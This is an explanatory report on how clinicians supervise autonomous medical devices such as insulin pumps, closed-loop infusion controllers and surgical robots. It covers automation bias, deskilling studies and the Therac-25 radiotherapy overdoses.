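# Human Control and Monitoring of Autonomous Medical Devices

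## What is an autonomous medical device, and what does supervising it involve?

An autonomous medical device carries out part of a diagnosis or treatment with little or no human action at the moment it acts. Examples include implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock; insulin pumps that adjust their own dose; surgical robots that steer their own camera; and some software that reads medical images. A clinician, carer or patient usually remains formally in charge of the device, but how much that person can do in practice depends on which functions the device performs, how fast it acts and who is watching.

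### Devices, intended use and operators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives the legal definition. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Unlike a drug, it does not work mainly by chemical action or metabolism. The definition covers both tongue depressors and closed-loop artificial pancreas systems. The European Union's definition, in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), is similar and lists software by name.

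Both definitions depend on what the manufacturer intends. The intended use is the general purpose of the device, including the disease it addresses and the patients it is for. Under the European regulation, the label, instructions and sales material all help establish it. The same code can therefore be a medical device or not, depending on its intended use. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA official, gives the example of an app that coaches its owner towards better sleep, which may need no FDA review. If the seller offered that app for diagnosing a sleep disorder, it would no longer qualify as a wellness product. Intended use also limits what the evidence covers. A trial of an automatic ventilator in sedated adults in intensive care gives a hospital little evidence about using it on children or in an ambulance.

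The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical products, defines the operator as the "person handling equipment" in *Medical electrical equipment* (2005). European law uses "user", which covers both health professionals and lay people, and the two terms are interchangeable for most purposes. The IEC adds that in home use the patient, the operator and the party accountable for maintaining the equipment can be the same person, which matters a good deal for autonomous devices. Someone who wears an insulin pump receives the drug, supervises its delivery and maintains the machine, and is asleep for perhaps a third of the time it runs. The IEC's companion standard for home equipment, *Medical electrical equipment* (2015), covers both lay operators and trained professionals, and it counts other places where patients spend time, including outdoors,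 as "home".

### Automatic and autonomous action

A machine that acts without a person may only be repeating a fixed response. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* (Gumbs, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) calls an action automatic if the device doesn't interpret data before acting. In an autonomous action, the device interprets sensor readings or runs a learned algorithm to decide whether to act, and sometimes how.

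Their example is a pair of powered staplers, which surgeons use to divide and join bowel. Johnson & Johnson's Echelon, in the version they describe, has no sensor and fires when the surgeon activates it. Medtronic's Signia first measures the thickness of the tissue between its jaws. It does not start if the tissue is too thick or too thin, and it stops partway if the tissue becomes too thick.

The stapler does not need machine learning to be autonomous, because checking a measurement against limits is a simple calculation. Its autonomy covers a single function. The surgeon chooses where to staple, positions the tool and activates it, and the device determines only whether the staples go in.

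*Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British study by the National Engineering Policy Centre that drew on expert interviews from 2021, uses a narrower definition. It classes a system as automated, not autonomous, if a clinician confirms its output and makes the final decision. On that basis, the Centre found no system in healthcare that was then operating autonomously in a complex environment. Yet Gumbs and colleagues had already described the implanted defibrillator as acting completely independently, since it diagnoses the abnormal rhythm and delivers the shock without any human input. The disagreement seems to be more about terminology than about the devices. The Centre mostly examined image-reading software, apps and console-operated robots, and its cases did not include defibrillators. The wider definition is more useful for questions of supervision. Under it, a device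 acts autonomously in a given function when it interprets data, selects an action and carries it out, however simple the rule it follows.

### Inside a closed-loop device

Many autonomous devices work by feedback. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes three parts: a sensor that measures something in the patient's body, a control algorithm that compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator that delivers or removes a drug, a liquid, a gas or energy.

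An insulin pump might have a glucose target of, say, 110 milligrams per decilitre. If the sensor reads 180, the algorithm calculates that glucose is 70 above target and sets a higher insulin rate, which the pump, acting as the actuator, delivers. As glucose falls, new sensor readings come closer to the target and the algorithm lowers the rate again. Once someone has set the target, this cycle runs without human action.

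The body's response makes glucose hard to control. Insulin takes time to work, so an algorithm that kept raising the dose until the reading came down would give too much and drive glucose below the target, an error engineers call overshoot. Patients also differ from one another and from day to day, and meals disturb the control cycle. The FDA expects manufacturers to measure these delays, differences and disturbances and to design the algorithm around them.

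An error in any part of the device also matters more in a closed loop. When a glucose meter reads somewhat too high, a person may doubt the number, but a closed-loop device turns it directly into a dose. The FDA therefore cautions that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may be too inaccurate for a closed-loop device. The agency also wants manufacturers to state whether the device itself will determine the target. A pump that does so has the same three parts as one that follows a doctor's target, but it also takes over the doctor's job of setting that target.

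### Three families of device

Insulin delivery is one of several closed-loop therapies. Others include anaesthesia machines that adjust the anaesthetic in response to exhaled gas or brain activity, ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply in response to blood oxygen levels, and systems that infuse fluid or drugs to keep blood pressure steady. Implanted defibrillators are also closed-loop devices, but they act only when an event occurs, while the others adjust continuously.

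Robotic devices move instruments or cameras. In a common arrangement, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. Denecke and Baudoin (2022), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems*, class this as a master–slave system with no autonomous element. They also describe robots that carry out pre-programmed tasks, either under the surgeon's control or in combination with the surgeon's own work. Autonomy tends to enter surgery one small function at a time. Agler gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software recognises instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. A Covidien product uses similar recognition only to mark on the screen where an instrument left the view, so the surgeon still controls every movement.

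Diagnostic software produces a finding, such as a suspicious area on a scan or an interpretation of a heart tracing. It has no actuator, so any harm comes through what somebody then does or fails to do. In 2023 the National Engineering Policy Centre still described these programs as decision support, with a clinician interpreting the output and choosing the treatment. The software becomes autonomous when its result goes to the patient, or on to the next step of care, before any clinician has examined the case. This difference matters in US law, which excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. One of the conditions Agler lists for this exclusion is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

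Agler's slides, dated 4 August 2026, give a working definition of autonomous medical devices as those that "can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention". The definition is broad enough to cover all three families, but it comes from one official's presentation and is not binding. It is also looser than the distinction between the two staplers, because a device qualifies simply by performing a task, so it could include much that is only automatic. It measures autonomy by how little the human does, whereas Gumbs and colleagues look at what the device does with data.

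Agler then describes a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy. Examples along this spectrum are AI interpretation of ultrasound and heart tracings, automated access to blood vessels, closed-loop ventilators, closed-loop anaesthesia, automatic insulin delivery and autonomous tasks in robotic surgery. Other writers divide the same range into numbered levels, usually from 0 to 5.

It is still unclear how the FDA will use such a spectrum. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that run on generative AI, and proposed a framework with two axes of risk. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The second axis is useful because a very independent device that can do little damage may need less watching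 than a barely independent one that can kill. A month later the FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots and scheduled a workshop for 2–3 December on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities, as Kelly reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

In a closed-loop device, the loop runs through the sensor, algorithm, actuator and body. Engineers and regulators also often describe the human role with the phrase "human in the loop", where "loop" refers to a loop of decisions. A person in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches while the device acts and can interrupt it. A person out of the loop does neither while the device runs.

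A person can be in, on, or out of the loop at different times while using the same device. For example, an insulin pump might require its wearer to confirm each mealtime dose but adjust the background dose by itself. The wearer is in the loop when confirming a dose at lunch. During the afternoon, they are on the loop because they can check the screen and suspend delivery. While asleep, they are out of the loop unless an alarm wakes them. By contrast, someone with an implanted defibrillator is out of the loop all day.

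### What supervision requires

Supervising a device means monitoring it and intervening when necessary, which includes more than stopping it. For example, if an insulin pump delivers too much, the wearer can suspend it to prevent another dose. Insulin already under the skin cannot be withdrawn, so the wearer can also eat sugar to treat the effects of the excess.

For supervision to be effective, four conditions have to hold together:

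1. The person can observe the device and its effect on the patient.
2. The person understands what they observe.
3. The person can act in time to prevent the harm or limit it.
4. The person has a control that works.

Suppose a ventilator lowers a patient's oxygen supply because a faulty probe overstates the patient's blood oxygen. A nurse at the far end of the ward may not see the change, and a nurse at the bedside may mistake it for a sign of recovery, since a recovering patient would also need less oxygen. A nurse who recognises the fault must still act while the patient can tolerate the shortage, and needs a manual mode that responds. Failure at any one of these points is enough to leave the patient short of oxygen.

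If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the conditions are not independent, so this figure is only a guide, but the chance that all four hold can never exceed the chance that the least likely one holds.

Regulators expect problems with several of these conditions. The FDA warned in 2023 that as functions pass to the device, the user's role can change from active to passive, and that a user who interacts less with the patient and device may not fully understand the state of either. This concerns the first two conditions. Agler adds that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Both sources list hazards for manufacturers to consider, and neither measures how often such failures happen.

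Manufacturers describe these possibilities using terms the IEC standard defines. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a pump's capacity to deliver too much insulin. Harm is the injury itself, such as a seizure from low blood glucose. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a device is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

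Human supervision is often one of the reasons given for calling a device safe, and it needs evidence like any other claim. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies from sectors such as nuclear power, rail and aviation. The workshop was about inspection robots, not medical devices. Participants wanted interfaces that give operators enough information, and a safety case that contains evidence that operators can intervene when needed.

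## How does the human's job change, and how well do people do the new job?

Automating a medical task usually gives people different work, and they may do it less well than the work it replaced. Blood pressure control in intensive care is a convenient example because nurses normally do it by hand and engineers are now building controllers to take it over.

### From adjusting the pump to reading its records

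In septic shock, a severe infection makes blood pressure collapse, and the patient may need a continuous infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The usual aim is a mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average over a heartbeat) of about 65 millimetres of mercury. A nurse reads the monitor, changes the pump rate, waits and reads again. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nurses followed detailed instructions, changing the dose every one or two minutes, and took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goal. In a separate trial of such drugs, 68–69% of hourly readings were outside the target range. There is a good case for automating this job, but the nurse who does it also learns how the patient responds and notices when a dose stops working.

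If software proposes each change and the nurse approves it, the nurse no longer has to work out the dose but still needs to know enough to recognise a bad one. One proposal every minute or two means 30 to 60 approvals an hour, for one drug in one patient. The laboratory version of Sriram and colleagues' controller adjusted its pump every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, which is too fast for anyone to meaningfully approve each change. The pump has to act first, so the nurse moves from approving each change ("in the loop") to monitoring the pump and intervening when necessary ("on the loop").

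The nurse's job is then to watch. The nurse can see the pressure, the target and the infusion rate, and can stop the pump, but on most shifts has no reason to. A hospital may well respond by giving the nurse more patients. Agler lists this as an advantage of closed-loop ventilation, which could let each caregiver manage more patients during a pandemic.

A nurse with enough patients stops watching any of them continuously and goes where an alarm sounds. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a device infusing fluid alert a clinician to take over if the patient does not respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. Guidance from the University of York on an autonomous infusion pump adds that the pump must detect the limits of its own performance, anticipate situations beyond them, and have a suitable plan for how, when and to whom it hands over control. A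 nurse in this role handles only the patients the controller could not manage, and arrives when things are already going wrong.

Finally, somebody may review the records afterwards. Some actions, such as some robotic eye surgery, are too fast or too fine for human control. For these, RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, recommends continuous oversight and periodic review of results in individual patients or groups. An audit comes too late to help the patient whose pressure fell, but it can reveal a pattern across hundreds of patients that a nurse at a single bedside would not see.

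These jobs overlap in practice. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of robotic surgery, describes automation as shifting work among gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One nurse might start the controller, watch it for an hour and take over during a bleed. Nobody knows yet whether the controller would outperform the nurse, because Sriram and colleagues have not compared it with human operators. They have tested it on a computer, on a laboratory bench and in anaesthetised pigs, where it kept pressure within 5 millimetres of the target for 57% of the time on average when giving norepinephrine.

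### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a basic problem with this kind of job in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider the operator unreliable try to remove that person from the system. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't, and automation makes both duties harder.

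Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Operators first lose the finer judgements of how large a correction to make and when to make it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching, a former expert may perform like a beginner, and will usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than normal. A nurse who is out of practice at adjusting norepinephrine might give too much, cut back too far, and then be unable to tell whether the swings in blood pressure come from the patient or from the dosing.

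The person taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring is also difficult because, as experiments on vigilance had shown, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, which leaves the question of who will notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check the computer's calculations as they happen, since the plant installed the computer because it calculates faster and takes more into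 account than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The results may look acceptable for too long, because good control can hide a growing fault. Sriram and colleagues' controller sets the infusion rate by adding three terms:

infusion rate = *K*ₚ × gap + *K*ᵢ × accumulated gap + *K*_d × rate of change of the gap

If a patient on an automated infusion pump starts to bleed slowly, the measured blood pressure stays slightly below target. The controller adds up this gap over time and increases the drug infusion to compensate. The monitor might show 63 or 64 the whole time, so a nurse who watches only the pressure would see little wrong until the drug reached its maximum rate, after which the pressure could fall quickly. A nurse adjusting the pump by hand would have noticed that the patient needed more and more of the drug.

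Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. The first supervisors of such a system can also make it look safer than it is, because they used to do the job by hand and still have the skill. Their successors will never have had a chance to learn it.

The paper is a short argument about industry, supported by a few studies and anecdotes, and it does not measure the size of any of these effects. Bainbridge also allows for exceptions, since operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and a process that can stop cheaply and safely can shut itself down. A norepinephrine infusion that a patient depends on is closer to Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in the air, which cannot stop.

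### Why a supervisor might fail to act

The same accident can have different human causes. For example, the pressure sensor on a blood pressure controller may slip below the level of the patient's heart and read too high. The controller then reduces the norepinephrine, the patient's true pressure falls, and the nurse fails to correct the problem.

A nurse who no longer adjusts the pump may lose situation awareness, which involves perceiving the relevant signs, understanding them and projecting what comes next. Adjusting the pump keeps nurses up to date, and without that work they may not know that the infusion has halved in ten minutes or what that is likely to lead to. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) reports that two experts found such errors in 81.5% of cases from a German incident reporting system (38.0%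 perception, 31.5% understanding and 12.0% projection). The cases covered anaesthesia and critical care in general, so they don't show how often automation causes these errors. A person can also lose awareness while concentrating hard. Marano and colleagues point out that a surgeon at a robot's console gets a rich view of the operating field but may miss cues from the rest of the room.

Complacency means that the nurse checks less often and less carefully. A nurse who checked every fifteen minutes when the controller was new might check only once an hour after months of finding nothing wrong. Each reduction is reasonable, given what the nurse has seen. RAPS compares this to a partly automated car that might go 100,000 kilometres before an accident, by which time the driver no longer pays enough attention to take back control.

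In automation bias, the nurse sees evidence against the device but gives it too little weight, partly because the device is usually right and partly because checking takes effort. For example, the nurse may see that the patient is pale and confused but still believe the screen, which shows a pressure of 66. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently.

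The loss of manual skill shows up only after the nurse has noticed the fault, understood it and switched to manual control. If the nurse has not adjusted this drug by hand for a year, the patient's blood pressure may then swing from too low to too high.

A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another. For example, a better display could help a nurse who has lost track of the infusion, but it won't restore lost skill at operating the pump.

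### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the medical experiments concern automation bias in clinicians who read AI advice. Researchers deliberately put errors into the advice and count how often the clinicians accept them.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image had a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

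| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The figures don't apply directly to clinics, because the AI was not real and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Rarer errors would do less total harm, but people might be worse at catching each one if Bainbridge is right that operators stop monitoring a system that has worked well for a long time.

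A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

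Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the result does not depend much on how good the model was, because the researchers planted the errors.

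This trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a no-advice baseline. It reports that correct advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, though a tenfold increase in the odds seems more plausible. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

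### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Automation might also affect how people work without it. Colonoscopy software marks suspected polyps on the live video. Doctors judge the quality of examinations partly by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

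The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most for cancer, barely changed per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

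The drop in detection has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop. Differences between the patients might also explain some of it. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean.

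Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used polyp-detection software. If doctors kept that habit on days without the software, they would still have their skill but would be looking less carefully, which is closer to complacency.

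A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' polyp detection after they used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from the starting rate.

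The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one, though on a different measure. The less experienced doctors were also gaining months of practice, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while the software is in regular use. This would reconcile the two studies, because the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using the AI altogether.

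Japanese data count somewhat against that idea. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients at a single centre that had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. As in Poland, colonoscopies with and without the software took place over the same period, but detection without it did not decline. However, ordinary learning over three years could have masked a small loss of skill. A temporary lapse in attention is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated a lasting loss of skill in experienced colonoscopists.

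### Watching a device that acts

In the experiments on advice, clinicians look at the AI's output and then act themselves. A radiologist looks at every mammogram and so sees any wrong suggestion, but a nurse supervising a blood pressure controller may be with another patient when the pump goes wrong. The radiologist also has time to think, while the nurse has to respond with the infusion still running. Device failures are also much rarer than the errors in the experiments. The experimenters put errors in 12 of the 50 mammograms and in half of the written cases, and a hospital would not keep a pump that failed so often. The percentages in those studies therefore can't serve as estimates of how often a supervisor would miss a device failure.

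There is much less direct evidence about supervising devices that act. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* reports that several randomised trials have shown closed-loop anaesthesia systems to work safely and effectively during surgery. It adds that developers have paid little attention to the switches between automatic and manual modes at the beginning and end of an anaesthetic, which the anaesthetist has to make by hand. A trial of how well a controller holds its target can't show whether someone who has watched it for two hours is ready to take over.

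Even milder forms of automation have had little study. In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (2020), Tse, Li and colleagues could cite only a handful of studies on whether automatic record keeping affects how anaesthetists monitor patients. Their simulator trial randomised 20 anaesthetists, so it could detect only a large effect.

This gap has practical causes. Participants are on guard after the first failure, so researchers can test each person's response to a surprise only once. On a real ward, if a device failed once in 1,000 hours, researchers would need about 50,000 hours of observation to see 50 takeovers. Simulators save that time, but people in them tend to expect trouble. A useful study of closed-loop anaesthesia or ventilation might randomly assign anaesthetists to manual or automatic control for an hour or more, then introduce a fault such as a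 disconnected drug line. It would record how long they took to notice the fault, identify it and get the patient back to a safe state.

When a person who has been watching an automated system has to take over, they are expected to act more slowly or less well than someone who has been in control throughout. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. There are good reasons to expect it in medicine, but they come largely from industry and from research on vigilance, and they do not show how much worse a nurse or anaesthetist would do.

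### Rejecting automation that works

People can also trust a device too little. Agler lists "automation rejection" among the risks of autonomous devices, because a user who distrusts correct recommendations or actions loses the benefit of them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge attributed this partly to skill and status, because people who can do a job well don't like just watching it, and running the process manually keeps them able to take over.

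The clearest medical data again come from systems that give advice. In a 2024 randomised trial, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes in detail, 50 doctors were given up to six written cases. Doctors who could use a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but doctors who could use it gained almost none of that advantage. Some may have dismissed correct answers, and others may not have known how to ask for them. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

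Irritation can also make people less willing to use a device. Pedersen and colleagues report that some colonoscopists found the software's sound signal disturbing and that false markings could be exhausting. They suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, which might help explain why the software made no measurable difference to their detection rate.

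Warning users to be more sceptical can therefore make their decisions less accurate. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 75, and their mistakes are unrelated. A doctor who always accepts the software's answer gets 90 right. A doctor who becomes generally suspicious and overrides 20 answers at random gets 87 right (72 of the 80 accepted and 15 of the 20 overridden). Scepticism helps only if doctors mainly override the software when it is wrong.

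### Training, explanations and practice

General training does not seem to be enough. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats for a model's explanations to doctors reading radiology cases. According to the trade article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow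 wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Step-by-step reasoning may work better because it gives the doctor something specific to check.

Warnings about individual cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating averaged from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

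The traffic light shows doctors where to be sceptical, which a general warning can't do, but it is also one more automated output for them to trust. The planted errors may have been easy for other models to detect. If all the models made the same mistake, the method would offer less protection, and doctors might accept the wrong answer more readily because it came with a green light. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

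Bainbridge recommends that people who must take over a device practice controlling it manually for a short period every shift or, failing that, on a simulator. A crude simulator is good enough for learning how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. People can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should cover general strategies for diagnosing problems as well as set responses to known failures. Bainbridge advises against making the system fail more often while it is in use to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

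The trials of wrong advice did not test rehearsal, and the colonoscopy studies give only an indirect hint about its effect. The Polish doctors practiced manually on a regular basis, doing nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, it did so despite that practice, and occasional manual control may help a supervisor's attention less than Bainbridge hoped it would help skill.

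## Why might a user be unable to see what the device is doing?

An alert nurse with intact manual skills can still miss a device failure if nothing the nurse can see or hear has changed. The device may act where nobody can watch it, or its screen may leave out important information. The screen may also show a reassuring number that is wrong, or one that is correct but a poor measure of the patient's condition.

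### Action out of sight

An implanted defibrillator works inside the chest. Its wearer feels the shock but can't tell whether the heart rhythm required it. A doctor can judge that only later, from the device's stored record. The wearer of an insulin pump can look up how much insulin the pump has delivered but can't see how much of it the body has used.

Even a device at the bedside may control something that nobody measures directly. A ventilator that adjusts a newborn's oxygen is meant to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The FDA says continuous blood sampling may be impossible in newborns, so the manufacturer has to rely on a pulse oximeter, a probe that estimates saturation through the skin. These probes can be less accurate at low saturations, when a nurse most needs an accurate reading.

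In radiotherapy the operator has to leave the room, because the beam would harm anyone who stayed with the patient. The operator can then monitor the treatment only through a screen, a camera and an intercom.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. An operator entered the prescription and started the beam, while software set up the machine, monitored it and turned the beam off. Eleven hospitals or clinics in the United States and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and government records.

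The best-documented accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986 a man came for his ninth electron treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. The operator positioned him, closed the door of the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal outside. Most patients received X-ray treatment, so the operator typed "x" out of habit instead of "e". She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready.

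The operator started the beam. After a moment the machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, so the patient appeared to have received almost nothing. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as was usual after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

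That day the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee being poured on his back. After eight earlier sessions he knew this was abnormal, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. He felt a second shock in his arm, reached the door and pounded on it.

The man was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations showed that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second and over an area about a centimetre across. Nobody at the hospital knew he had been overdosed. A doctor suspected an electric shock, the hospital's physicist found the machine's calibration within limits, and the centre kept treating patients with it for the rest of the day. The man died of complications five months later.

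The low dose on the display probably came from the chambers that measured the beam. They had saturated, meaning that the radiation exceeded what they could register. An FDA memorandum quoted in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, noted that the program did not alert the operator when this happened. When the hospital's physicist later recreated the fault, his own instrument had the same problem. It first read about 804 rads, and he found that the dose was above 4,000 only after he had extended the instrument's range.

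The screen also misled operators about the machine's setup. If an operator corrected the prescription quickly enough, one part of the program did not register the change and kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software did not check for this mismatch. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the operator had no way of knowing that the beam did not match it.

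Three weeks later the same operator treated another man at Tyler, for skin cancer on his face, and again corrected an "x" to an "e". This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and ran in. The intercom made the danger obvious, and the physicist took the machine out of service immediately, but it couldn't have saved the patient because the overdose was over before anyone could react. He died on 1 May. A working intercom in March might have prevented the second press of the key and perhaps the second accident.

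The hospitals also couldn't see one another's accidents. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL about a patient's strange burns in January 1986, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. It also said there had apparently been no similar cases, although there had been two. In Marietta, Georgia, the first known victim told the technician "You burned me", and the technician answered that this was not possible.

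The Therac-25 is an old machine, and some of its faults would be hard to repeat under modern standards for alarms and software. Leveson and Turner nevertheless warn against blaming one coding error. The older Therac-20 contained the same error, but it had independent protective circuits, so the fault only blew fuses. Leveson, quoted in the engineering magazine Create Digital, argues that manufacturers can't leave operators to verify a machine without giving them a way to detect errors.

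### Alarms that are too many or too vague

The operator at Tyler got a vague warning that resembled many earlier ones that had meant nothing. The Therac-25's warning codes ran from 1 to 64, and according to the FDA memorandum, the operator's manual didn't mention them. Most stops had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to having become insensitive to malfunctions, after being taught that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

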